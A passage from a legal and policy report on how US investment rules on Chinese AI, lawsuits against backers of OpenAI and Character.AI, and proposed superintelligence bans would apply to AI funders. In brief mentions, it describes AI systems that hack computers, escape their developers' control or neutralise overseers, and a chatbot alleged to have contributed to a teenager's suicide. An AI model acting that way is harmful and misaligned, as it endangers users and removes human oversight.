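Investment is illegal above the higher limits, and above a lower one the investor must report it to Treasury within 30 days of completing the deal. The company's intended customers can also trigger the ban or the reporting requirement.

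| What the Chinese company develops | What the rule requires of the investor |
|---|---|
| An AI system trained with more than 10^25 operations | Do not invest |
| An AI system trained with more than 10^24 operations, mainly on biological sequence data | Do not invest |
| An AI system designed only for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use, or which the company intends for such use | Do not invest |
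| Any other AI system trained with more than 10^23 operations | Report the investment |
| Any other AI system designed for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use | Report the investment |
| Any other AI system that the company intends for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing (trial attacks on computer systems) or controlling robots | Report the investment |

A duty to report becomes a ban if the company is on certain American blacklists, such as the Commerce Department's Entity List.

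A cluster of 10,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would pass the limit of 10^23 operations in about seven hours and the limit of 10^25 in about 29 days.

The rule bans investment in military or surveillance systems that have no other use, but an investor may only have to report an investment in a system that does. For example, if a company designs image-recognition software for both factories and weapons, an investor only has to report the investment, unless the company intends the military to use it. Outsiders will often find that intention hard to establish. Computing power is easier to check, because a laboratory has to plan its chips and training time before it knows what the finished model can do.

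But the number of operations is only a rough guide to a model's capabilities. Better training methods let a laboratory build a stronger model with the same computing power, so models under a fixed limit can become more capable each year. The rule therefore requires Treasury to review its limits periodically. Several proposed bans on superintelligence also use limits on computing power and would need similar reviews.

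A company "develops" an AI system if it designs one or substantially modifies someone else's. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2024), building an application on another company's model does not count as development, but removing that model's safeguards does. Fine-tuning a model (training it a little further) for internal, non-commercial use generally does not count.

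### Which investments the rule covers

The rule mainly targets private equity investment. It covers buying shares in a private company, acquiring debt that can later turn into shares, and converting that debt. It also covers joint ventures and setting up new operations in China. It covers a loan only if the lender gets something that normally comes with ownership, such as a share of the profits or the right to appoint directors.

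The rule therefore does not cover ordinary loans. It also does not cover contracts for consulting, procurement or technology licences, unless someone uses them to evade it, though other laws may apply. The rule allows Americans to work for a Chinese laboratory and accept its shares as pay. They may help to train a model above the limit, but they may not buy private shares in the company that trains it.

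The largest exception is for publicly traded securities. It covers shares on any exchange in the world, with no limit on value. Shares in American-registered index funds and mutual funds are exempt too, without the 5 per cent limit in the Dutch weapons law. Investors lose these exemptions if they obtain more than the standard rights of a minority shareholder. Those standard rights include a veto over the sale of all the company's assets.

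In the notice accompanying the rule, the U.S. Treasury said it had exempted investments that were less likely to help develop dangerous technology. This makes sense for shares that one investor buys from another. But guidance issued in December 2025 extended the exception to follow-on offerings, in which a listed company sells additional shares, as Mondaq's *New Treasury Guidance Clarifies Publicly Traded Securities Exception to Outbound Rule* (2026) reports. The company can receive the buyers' money directly in these sales.

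The rule has no general exemption for small stakes in private companies, but it exempts small investments made through a fund. An American who becomes a limited partner in a foreign fund, putting in money without managing it, may be covered if they know the fund will probably invest in Chinese AI. They are exempt if they commit no more than $2 million, or if the fund promises in a binding contract not to use their money for a covered deal. A hundred Americans could therefore each put $2 million into a foreign-run fund, which could invest all $200 million in one Chinese laboratory. None of them would have broken the rule, as long as they had not arranged this to evade it.

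The rule applies only to new investments. An investor who bought private shares in 2024 may keep them no matter how large the company's next model is. Ireland's weapons law, by contrast, requires public funds to sell shares they already own in companies it covers.

### What investors must find out

An investor breaks the rule only if they know the relevant facts, but the rule defines knowledge broadly. It includes being aware that something is very probably true or will very probably happen, and having "reason to know" it. Treasury may treat investors as knowing anything they could have learned through "a reasonable and diligent inquiry". This is close to the standard the jury applied to BNP Paribas.

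Treasury looks at what the investor asked the company, whether they sought written assurances, and how they used public and private information. It counts evasive answers or a refusal to give assurances as a warning sign. An investor who discovers after the deal that the rule covered it must report this within 30 days. Reporting does not prevent Treasury from finding that the investor should have known before the deal.

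Treasury does not approve deals in advance and has said it does not intend to publish a list of covered companies. Each investor is responsible for checking whether a company is covered, so the rule, unlike Belgium's weapons law, does not depend on a government list.

Treasury estimated that complying with its draft rule would directly cost all investors together between $2.8 million and $6.1 million a year. Several commenters thought this was too low. One said investors would also keep records of deals outside the rule to protect themselves, and Treasury replied that most investments already involve some checks and record-keeping. Another said the impact would be at least ten times higher, but Treasury replied that the commenter had given no supporting data. Even ten times Treasury's estimate would be small compared with the billions of dollars that AI developers raise.

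### A $50 million investment under the rule

Suppose an American venture fund pays $50 million for new shares in a private Chinese laboratory. The laboratory is designing a model with 500 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. It plans to train the model on 10 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token:

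6 × 500 billion × 10 trillion = 3 × 10^25 FLOP

That is three times the limit, and the fund could work it out from two figures in the laboratory's plans.

The purchase is probably illegal even though the training has not begun. The ban covers a company that "develops" a system trained above the limit, and the definition of developing includes design. The fund also knows that the run is very likely to happen. The fund could point out that the provision on joint ventures mentions what the venture "plans" to do, while the provision on buying shares does not. That argument would be stronger if nobody had started designing the model and the run were only an ambition for a later year.

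If the laboratory's shares already traded in Hong Kong, the fund could legally buy new ones in a follow-on offering, provided it received only standard minority rights. The laboratory could get the same $50 million and spend it on the same run.

If the model had 50 billion parameters instead, training would take 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the fund could buy the private shares but would have to report the purchase. The purchase would still be illegal if the laboratory was training the model mainly on genetic sequences, because the limit for biological data is 10^24 FLOP.

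If the fund made an ordinary $50 million loan at a fixed interest rate, the rule would neither prohibit the loan nor require the fund to report it, even if the contract reserved the money for the training run. Under an assistance clause, an earmarked loan is the clearest case of prohibited finance.

The executive order helps to explain the difference. It was concerned partly with the "intangible benefits" that often come with American investment, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). A venture fund may give a young company advice, contacts and a better reputation, while a lender or a buyer of listed shares usually provides only money. The distinction is reasonable if the main worry is American expertise, but it would work badly in a ban on superintelligence, because developers need enormous sums for computing power, and a loan or a public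 share sale can supply them as well as a venture fund can.

The rule also cannot stop foreign investors from replacing American ones. During the consultation, some commenters warned that this would happen, and Treasury agreed that the rule would work better if allies adopted similar ones. If a Japanese investor put in the $50 million instead, the laboratory could do the same run.

### Penalties and the first fine

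The maximum civil penalty is the greater of twice the value of the deal or a fixed sum, which was $368,136 when Treasury issued the rule and rises with inflation. The venture fund in the example could therefore face a penalty of up to $100 million. Treasury can also cancel a prohibited investment or force the investor to sell it.

Anyone who wilfully violates the rule, or wilfully aids or abets a violation, commits a crime and can be fined up to $1 million and imprisoned for up to 20 years. A banker who deliberately helped the fund hide its purchase could go to prison for assisting the investment, even though the training that the investment paid for was not a crime.

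Treasury issued its first fine under the rule in July 2026 and announced it on 7 October, according to Simpson Thacher's *Treasury Announces First Enforcement Penalty for Violation of the Outbound Investment Security* (2026). The $200,000 fine was for Amidi, the American parent of the organisation behind the start-up investor Plug and Play, which had failed to report an investment by a Chinese fund that Amidi controlled. In April 2025 the fund had invested about $92,478 in Noematrix, a private Shanghai company that develops AI for robots.

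The investment only had to be reported, so the case did not test the ban or the limit of 10^25 operations. But it shows that Treasury will act over a small sum, and that investing through a foreign fund does not remove the American parent's duties. The fine was more than twice the amount invested. By contrast, no one appears to have been fined under the national laws against investing in cluster munitions.

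Treasury received about 100 reports of investments in the rule's first 21 months. In 2024 it had estimated that the rule would affect 318 deals a year, or more than 500 over 21 months. The gap is weak evidence that investors are breaking the rule, because Treasury deliberately set its estimate high to allow for poor data, and some investors may have avoided Chinese AI altogether. Treasury has said it is watching for prohibited or unreported deals.

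### The 2025 Act and a proposal to drop the limits

In December 2025 Congress wrote the programme into law through the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, part of the defence law for fiscal 2026. The original rule had rested on the president's emergency powers. The Act adds Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia to the countries covered, and supercomputing and hypersonic systems to the technologies. Treasury must issue final rules by 13 March 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026). The existing rule applies until then.

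On 22 October 2026 Treasury published a draft that would abandon the current system of limits for AI. It would ban investment in any covered company that develops a "super intelligence system", as WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026) explains. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general, so the ban would not be limited to systems far more capable than humans, or even to large models.

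In the example, buying private shares in the laboratory would become illegal even if its model needed only 3 × 10^22 FLOP, a size that does not by itself require a report today. An investor would only have to work out whether the company developed AI, not how large the training run was. According to Wiseman and Tang's *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026), the draft would still exclude many financial investments, including stock purchases. If the final rule keeps that exclusion, Americans could still buy listed shares in the largest Chinese developers but could not invest privately in much smaller ones.

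Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) calls the draft's prohibitions "uncharacteristically broad" for this administration and attributes them to technological competition with China. A government that wants to slow a rival's whole AI industry has little reason to exempt small models. A ban on superintelligence would have a different purpose, and its drafters would still need a way to separate the dangerous work from the rest, so the draft is not evidence that limits on computing power failed. The public can comment on the draft until 7 December 2026.

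Senator Josh Hawley proposed a broader ban in January 2025. His bill, S.321, would prohibit American investment in Chinese AI development, trade with China in AI technology, and joint research with China. Congress has not passed it. Like the Treasury rule, it would still let Americans fund the same work in the United States.

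## Funders of OpenAI and Character.AI in American courts

American law generally lets investors fund frontier AI in the United States, so people who object to a backer's role have had to accuse it of helping with an ordinary civil wrong. Elon Musk accused Microsoft of helping OpenAI's leaders betray a charity. The mother of a boy who died by suicide accused Google of helping put a defective chatbot on the market. Federal judges let both claims go forward, but no court decided whether either backer was liable.

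### Microsoft's deals with OpenAI

Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit that would develop AI for the public benefit. Musk gave it about $38 million and left its board in February 2018. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary, which received nearly all its intellectual property and staff. Musk sued in August 2024, calling this a breach of charitable trust. He claimed that OpenAI held his gifts for a particular charitable purpose and had used them for something else.

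Microsoft invested $13 billion in OpenAI's subsidiary and its successor between 2019 and 2023. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers set out the terms in a ruling of 15 January 2026, which FindLaw published as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*.

| Date | Cash | Limit on Microsoft's return | What else the companies agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | Microsoft would build a supercomputer to train OpenAI's models and be its only cloud supplier, and got exclusive rights to sell one model for a year |
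| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | More supercomputing capacity and wider commercial rights |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising by 20 per cent a year from 2025 | More capacity and wider rights again |

How directly help contributes to a wrong depends on which wrong is alleged. A supercomputer built to train these models would have been very direct help if the alleged wrong had been training them. But Musk's complaint was about OpenAI's turn to profit, so the supercomputer mattered only as far as it made that turn possible.

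In the January ruling, the judge dismissed two of Musk's claims against Microsoft. One depended on a contract claim Musk had already dropped. The other failed because he had no evidence that Microsoft had received anything directly from him. That left the claim that Microsoft had aided and abetted a breach of fiduciary duty, the duty of loyalty people owe when they manage something for others.

### What Microsoft knew

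Under California law, a helper is liable if it knows that someone else's conduct is a breach of duty and gives "substantial assistance or encouragement". A vague suspicion is not enough. The helper must actually know of the specific wrong, although a jury may infer this knowledge from the circumstances. Microsoft argued that it had not intended to help with any breach, but Gonzalez Rogers replied that California law does not separately require intent, so wanting only a good return was no defence.

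Microsoft asked the judge to end the claim without a trial, but contested only whether it had known of a breach. The judge therefore did not have to decide whether Microsoft's $13 billion and several rounds of supercomputing counted as substantial assistance.

Musk's best evidence was an email from March 2018, more than a year before Microsoft invested. After Altman described plans for a commercial venture, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote to colleagues: "I wonder if the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans?" Scott could not imagine that they had funded an open research effort so that it could become closed and profit-making. According to notes of an October 2020 meeting, Microsoft executives talked about not wanting "to get caught up in something". Chief executive Satya Nadella said they needed to think through Musk's view of a "closed" OpenAI. In 2022, Microsoft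 learned that Altman wanted to end the nonprofit's formal control.

In Microsoft's favor, no witness had testified that anyone told the company about duties to Musk. OpenAI's application for tax exemption mentioned no agreement with him, and in each investment contract OpenAI had promised that the deal would not breach its obligations to anyone else. Gonzalez Rogers held that this evidence contradicted Musk's account without disproving it, so the claim had to go to trial.

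Scott's email is weaker evidence than it first looks, because Musk needed to prove that Microsoft knew of a breach of duty. The email shows that a senior executive saw a conflict between the plan and what donors probably expected, but donors can be disappointed without having any legal right to object. Still, the ruling is a warning to investors who rely on written assurances. OpenAI's promises were useful evidence for Microsoft, but Microsoft still faced a trial because its own executives' messages were evidence against it.

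### The jury's answer: too late

The trial began in Oakland on 27 April 2026. In an interview for The American Lawyer's *Litigators of the Week* (2026), Microsoft's lawyers described their defence, which presented the company as a responsible partner that arrived after Musk had left, when OpenAI needed "massive amounts of compute and capital". Nadella testified that Musk had his phone number but never called to object to any of three major steps in the partnership.

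This defence was risky because the more OpenAI had needed Microsoft's money and machines, the harder it would have been to call the help insubstantial if the jury had found a breach.

The jurors never got that far because on 18 May, after less than two hours, all nine found that Musk had sued too late, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026). The defendants had argued for a three-year limit. Musk said he realised what was happening only in late 2022, when he heard about the $10 billion deal. But in September 2020 he had written publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft", and Microsoft's lawyer ended his closing argument by telling jurors to remember that post.

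The verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it at once and dismissed the claims, including the aiding claim against Microsoft. As Local News Matters explained, that claim could not succeed without the claim for breach of trust. Nobody had decided whether OpenAI's leaders broke a trust or whether Microsoft knowingly helped them. A separate financing offence, like the one for terrorism, does not depend on the main claim in this way.

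Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said he would take it to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. By 22 May he had asked for permission to appeal before the rest of the case, including his antitrust claims, was decided, and OpenAI had opposed the request. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor quoted in Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, said that such findings can rarely be appealed because a time limit is usually a clear rule. There was no sign of an appeal ruling by early December 2026. If Musk won an appeal, the claim against Microsoft could return, and a court might have to decide whether this kind of investment is substantial assistance.

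### Google and Character.AI

Character.AI is an app for talking to chatbots that play characters, many of them fictional. Sewell Setzer III started using it in April 2023, when he was 14, and became deeply attached to one of the characters. He died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that runs the app, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google.

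Judge Anne Conway's *Order* (2025), issued on 21 May in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, let most of the case proceed, including the claim that Google had aided and abetted Character.AI's wrongdoing. A judge must assume at that stage that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling is evidence of what a plaintiff must allege about a backer, but not of what Google did.

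According to Garcia, the connection began at Google, where Shazeer and De Freitas had worked on LaMDA, a language model designed for open-ended conversation. They wanted to release it in 2021, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Google employees had warned that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to a chatbot's words. Shazeer and De Freitas left that November to found Character.AI, which launched its chatbot about a year later.

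In May 2023 Google began supplying Character.AI with cloud computing, including the specialised chips that ran its model. In return Google received a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares. In August 2024 the companies announced a $2.7 billion deal under which Google licensed Character.AI's technology and rehired the founders and several key employees.

Florida's test for aiding and abetting resembles California's. The helper must give substantial assistance and actually know of the wrong. It is not enough that a more careful company would have known. Judge Conway thought Google's internal research on the dangers of LaMDA could support an inference that Google knew Character.AI was distributing a defective product.

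Google also objected that nobody can aid a product-liability wrong, because a manufacturer can be liable for a defect it knew nothing about. Conway disagreed because a helper might know of the defect even if the law does not require the manufacturer to. A plaintiff therefore has to prove more about a backer's knowledge than about the developer's.

To show that Google had assisted Character.AI, Garcia alleged that the app "wouldn't be a product" without Google's chips. The Supreme Court had rejected the claim against Twitter in Taamneh partly because Twitter offered the same service to everyone. Conway said Google's services were different because only "highly sophisticated parties" could get them and Google had fitted them to Character.AI's needs. She also cited the amount and duration of Google's help and the close relationship between the companies.

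Some of this reasoning might not have survived a trial. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, noted that Conway could not yet consider anything Google or Character.AI had done since 2021 to fix the problem. If Google believed the problem was fixed, it did not know that the product was defective. The warning also concerned LaMDA, and Garcia had only alleged that Character.AI built its model on LaMDA. Many companies rent computing from Google, so the allegation that Google tailored its service is a better reason to distinguish Taamneh than the sophistication of the customers.

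The evidence was never tested that way, because the parties told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle. They did not disclose the terms.

### Why Google and not the venture investors

Garcia sued Google, a backer of Character.AI that had supplied computing power, had known the founders for years and had studied the dangers of a similar model. She did not sue the investors who supplied the $193 million Character.AI raised at about the time of its cloud deal with Google.

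Google's largest payment, the $2.7 billion deal, added little support to the aiding claim. It came just over five months after Sewell's death, so neither the licence fee nor the rehiring of the founders can have contributed to his death. At most, they could serve as evidence of how close the companies had already been. Before his death, Google had mainly given Character.AI the use of its machines in exchange for a note that might convert into shares. A chipmaker or cloud company might make a similar exchange with a frontier developer today, and Conway's ruling suggests that a court would examine such an exchange much more closely than a cash investment.

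The funders' alleged knowledge was also unusual. Google had built its own conversational model and decided not to release it, whereas a venture fund would normally know only what the founders and the press told it. Microsoft was in a similar position because Altman had discussed his plans with its executives. Backers that work closely with a developer learn more about its risks and leave emails and reports that a plaintiff can later use.

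Conway allowed a second claim, which treated Google as a component maker rather than a helper. Garcia argued that Google had supplied a defective component of the app, or had helped build its own technology into the app in a way that made the app defective. A component maker can be liable for its own part in the harm, even if it did not know of the defect. Goldman worried that this could make any company that licenses a language model responsible for harm done by other companies' apps. If so, an investor that also provides the model would face more risk from product liability law than from any rule about assistance.

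### What protects an ordinary shareholder

Limited liability is the rule that shareholders are not responsible for a company's debts. If a court ordered Anthropic to pay victims more than it owned, someone who had bought $8,300 of its shares could lose the $8,300 but would not have to pay the shortfall.

Garcia tried to bring Shazeer and De Freitas before a Florida court by treating them and the company as one. Conway explained that Florida law allows this only if the plaintiff shows that the shareholders dominated the company so completely that it had no real independent existence, that they used it fraudulently or for some other improper purpose, and that this caused the injury. Owning and controlling all the shares is not enough. Conway did not decide whether the founders met this test, and gave Garcia time to look for evidence.

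In a Florida court, a controlling shareholder who has not misused the company normally keeps limited liability. Control therefore matters less there than it does in the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's reading of the nuclear ban.

Limited liability does not protect shareholders from claims over their own conduct. Musk accused Microsoft, and Garcia accused Google, of wrongdoing of their own, for which an investor can owe far more than it invested. Musk's suit asked for $150 billion according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026), and $134 billion according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). Either sum is more than ten times what Microsoft had invested in OpenAI by 2023.

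Buying new shares is also an investor's own act, so in principle a plaintiff could call it assistance, and limited liability would not be a defense. A small investor would still have good defenses, because the purchase contributed almost nothing to the company's work and the investor did not know of any specific wrong.

### The 2026 suit to stop frontier development

Gonzalez Rogers kept evidence about AI safety out of the Musk trial. She said a federal court might one day hold a trial over AI damaging humanity, but "that is not this trial". On 12 November 2026 four nonprofit groups, including Public Citizen, brought a case much closer to that description in a California state court against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. Swenson (2026) reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that the groups want a judge to stop these companies from developing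 or deploying new AI models. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), they also want to keep AI systems from independently conducting or directing research into more capable systems.

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) targets developers. Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank are not defendants. Two defendants do hold stakes in developers. Google has invested in Anthropic, and the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, owns part of OpenAI's business. The complaint groups both with the other defendants as "Frontier AI Companies".

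The groups argue that some frontier development is already illegal. Bot Mutiny's news article *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the groups call unlawful. Two concern development itself: building artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI. The other three concern deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, hack other people's computers or can escape their developers' control. The groups also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance, an old legal category for activities that endanger the community.

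California's Unfair Competition Law lets courts stop business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, and a practice is usually "unlawful" because it breaks some other law. Hacking is the easiest of the five to bring under this law because computer-crime laws already forbid it, although the companies can reply that nobody told their agents to break into anything. The claim about superintelligence is much harder because no statute bans developing it. A judge would have to find the ban in general rules about unfairness and nuisance, which would be a remarkable step for a trial court against an entire industry. There was no sign of a ruling by early December.

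The complaint cites the version of Anthropic's share registration document filed on 10 November, which warned that a catastrophic AI incident might do more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover. People who bought shares in the offering the following week could have read that warning. But the warning described only a risk, and the tests that Gonzalez Rogers and Conway applied require knowledge of an actual wrong, so having read it would not be enough to meet them.

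An injunction would quickly change funders' position, because American courts can punish outsiders who know of an injunction and help a defendant disobey it. If the groups obtained an order against training more capable models, a bank that then knowingly paid for a forbidden training run could be in contempt of court, even though no legislature had banned the work. The same could happen in Florida, whose attorney general has asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Bot Mutiny reported in mid-November that the request was still pending.

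## Proposed bans on superintelligence and what they would mean for funders

A draft international agreement, a bill in the US Congress and a bill in the British parliament would each ban superintelligence. None of them is close to becoming law. The American bill would reportedly make it illegal to fund some AI systems, which would avoid the argument over whether "assist" includes funding. The draft agreement's central articles ban large training runs and do not mention investors.

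### The draft agreement: control the chips

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group, expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. In November 2025, its researchers published a draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The draft proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither.

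A cluster of 10,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would pass the lower limit in about 42 minutes and the upper limit in just under three days. The upper limit is a tenth of the limit in the US rule on investment in Chinese AI. Some existing models already exceed it, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and because better methods keep raising what a model of a given size can do.

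*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book from MIRI, is a closely related text with different governing bodies. Its Article I says a party may not develop or "seek to develop" superintelligence "by any means", or "engage in or permit activities that materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence).

Article I uses the word "assist" for a duty to help with enforcement. Each party must "assist, or not impede" reasonable measures by other parties to prevent development in countries outside the treaty. The weapons treaties use the same word to forbid states from helping the people making the weapon.

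The enforcement duty could still affect some funders. Suppose the United States and China barred their banks from lending to a developer in a country outside the treaty, and Japan, a party, let its own banks lend to that developer instead. The United States and China could accuse Japan of impeding their measures. Japan could answer that it had only declined to join in, which the word "or" seems to allow.

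It is less clear whether a party that lets its banks finance a foreign developer "permits" a forbidden activity. Japan, for example, cannot stop a training run in a country outside the treaty, so it would be in breach only if a Japanese bank's loan were itself an activity that "materially advances" superintelligence. In ordinary English, a $10 billion loan for a training run surely does that. But Article I covers only activities "as described in this Treaty", and Article IV, which bans the large runs, forbids a party to let "any entity within its jurisdiction" conduct one. A bank that lends to a foreign laboratory does not conduct a training run. Articles I to IV mention money only in connection with the treaty agency's own budget and administration, so they give little support to treating the loan as a forbidden activity.

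A government's own spending is easier to judge, because a state that paid a foreign laboratory to build superintelligence would arguably be seeking to develop it "by any means".

Article II would make such a case easier to prove. If a run breaks the Article IV limits without authorisation, the treaty assumes that its aim is to create superintelligence, so a government that had paid for it could not argue that the developer only wanted a better chatbot. This assumption doesn't cover what the funder knew, so a government could still argue that the developer had deceived it about the size of the run.

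The draft relies mainly on controlling chips. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a facility that inspectors monitor. The treaty would also deny countries outside it AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. A chipmaker that sent processors to a developer in one of those countries in return for shares would therefore be subject to the treaty's controls, while an investor who sent cash might not be.

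That gap would matter little if the chip controls worked, because a developer cannot train a large model with money alone, but it would matter much more if developers could buy smuggled chips.

Scher and colleagues would use economic sanctions, where necessary, to press reluctant countries to join the agreement, and they accept that it would impose costs on financial markets. But they want people to keep using today's AI, so a company like Anthropic could continue selling access to its existing models. A general loan to such a company might fund that lawful business or a secret training run.

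### The American bill: a ban on funding

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. According to Stan (2026), *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill would count a system as superintelligent if it outperformed people in most cognitive domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also included systems that only match human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so.

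The bill would also immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

Sanders and Casar's summary mentioned only developing and deploying superintelligence. But the bill they introduced three weeks later would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in a libertarian magazine. The bill defines this as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six, including the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it.

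Under that provision, funding would itself be a prohibited act, so prosecutors would not need to show that it counted as assistance. But the ban applies to funding a system, and investors usually fund a company. The Swiss and Belgian weapons laws took opposite approaches to that distinction. A loan earmarked for training a model with a listed trait clearly funds the system. A general loan to a developer that makes little else probably does too, but whether a general loan to a conglomerate like Alphabet does is debatable. Buying existing shares from another investor would be hard to describe as funding the developer's system.

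Reason also reports that the criminal penalties extend to reckless violations. Roughly, people are reckless if they know of a serious risk and take it without good reason. Recklessness is easier to prove than knowledge, and much easier to prove than purpose, the standard that protected Talisman. The sponsors have said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". An investor who read that and then bought new shares in a leading developer would find it hard to deny knowing of the risk. Even the person who paid $8,300 for 100 new Anthropic shares could in theory face charges if the law set no minimum amount, although a prosecutor would have little reason to bring them.

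In their summary, the sponsors proposed up to 20 years in prison for people who attempt "to violate or circumvent" the pause and the bans, and the "corporate death penalty", or dissolution, for companies. They compared the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. An investor who hid a payment behind a foreign company would be an obvious example of circumvention. If funding is a violation, a bank that financed a banned system could be dissolved.

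Dissolving a developer would also hurt shareholders who had done nothing wrong, and for an ordinary investor that is a much more realistic danger than prison. When a company closes, its creditors are paid before its shareholders. Most of an AI company's market value depends on future profits, so shareholders might recover very little.

*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) notes that the bill has poor prospects in the current Republican-controlled Congress. It will lapse when that Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes first. Casar has said that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement would be an important priority for the next Congress. A narrower ban would make it harder to decide which investors were liable, because using AI to improve AI is one of many activities at an AI company, and shareholders cannot tell whether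 their money pays for it.

### When a criminal law does not mention funders

A federal ban would reach some funders even if it did not mention them, because the general federal statute on accomplices would apply. Section 2 of Title 18 of the United States Code punishes anyone who "aids, abets, counsels, commands, induces or procures" a federal crime as if they had committed it, so a funder convicted as an accomplice could receive the same sentence as the developer.

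In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court held that an accomplice must do something to further the crime and must intend to help bring it about. Someone who takes an active part in a crime, knowing all of its elements, has that intent. The case arose from a marijuana sale that ended in gunfire after a buyer ran off with the drugs. Prosecutors charged Justus Rosemond with using a gun in a drug crime, arguing that he had either fired the gun or helped the person who did. The Court said that to be convicted as an accomplice, Rosemond had to have known about the gun early enough to walk away. The trial judge had not told the jury this, so the Court sent the case back.

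The size of an investor's payment would matter less under this test than under the ICRC's test of significant contribution, because the Court said that even a small contribution can make someone an accomplice. A small shareholder's best defence would therefore be lack of intent.

The Court left open the situation that most resembles ordinary finance. In a footnote, it mentioned a gun dealer who sells to a criminal, "knowing but not caring how the gun will be used", and declined to say whether the dealer would be guilty. A bank that knowingly lends at a fixed rate to a developer planning a banned training run is in much the same position, because it would earn the same interest if the loan funded something legal.

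A venture investor with a board seat who votes for the run and then pays for it is more like Rosemond, because the investor takes part in the venture. Someone who buys new shares and learns of the run a month later knew too late, because selling the shares does not take their money back from the company. A lender paying out a loan in instalments can still stop the next one, so if it pays after learning of the run, it can no longer say it had no chance to withdraw.

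If inspectors stopped a training run before it began, prosecutors could not rely on section 2 alone and would need to charge its funders with attempt or conspiracy.

The law in England and Wales is tougher on lenders. Under the Serious Crime Act 2007, it is an offence to do something capable of assisting a crime while believing that the crime will happen and that the act will assist it. The crime itself need not take place. A bank that financed a banned training run in London, expecting it to go ahead, could be guilty even if it did not care what the developer did with its computers, though it could try to show in its defence that it had acted reasonably.

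This general offence would apply to crimes created by the British bill, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, if parliament passed it. ControlAI, which campaigns for a worldwide ban, wrote the bill with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it on 8 September 2026. The bill would ban the development of systems that could seriously damage national security because they can neutralise or get around the human authorities meant to control them. It would enforce the ban through new criminal offences, punishable by fines or prison, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The government will not support the bill, according to Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), and bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government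 support.

### Four ways to write the rule

Drafters of a ban can leave funders out, forbid assistance in general, forbid financing by name, or list the companies that nobody may fund.

| Drafting choice | What it gains | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | The text is short, and negotiators avoid a fight over banks and pension funds | In a treaty, almost no duty to stop funders; in a criminal law, uncertainty about lenders who know but do not care |
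| General assistance clause | It covers chips, staff and advice as well as money, and states know it from weapons treaties | Governments may disagree for decades about ordinary loans and shares |
| Named ban on financing | It plainly covers money, and prosecutors can act before any training starts | Drafters must define financing, and a careless definition omits chips or includes every shareholder |
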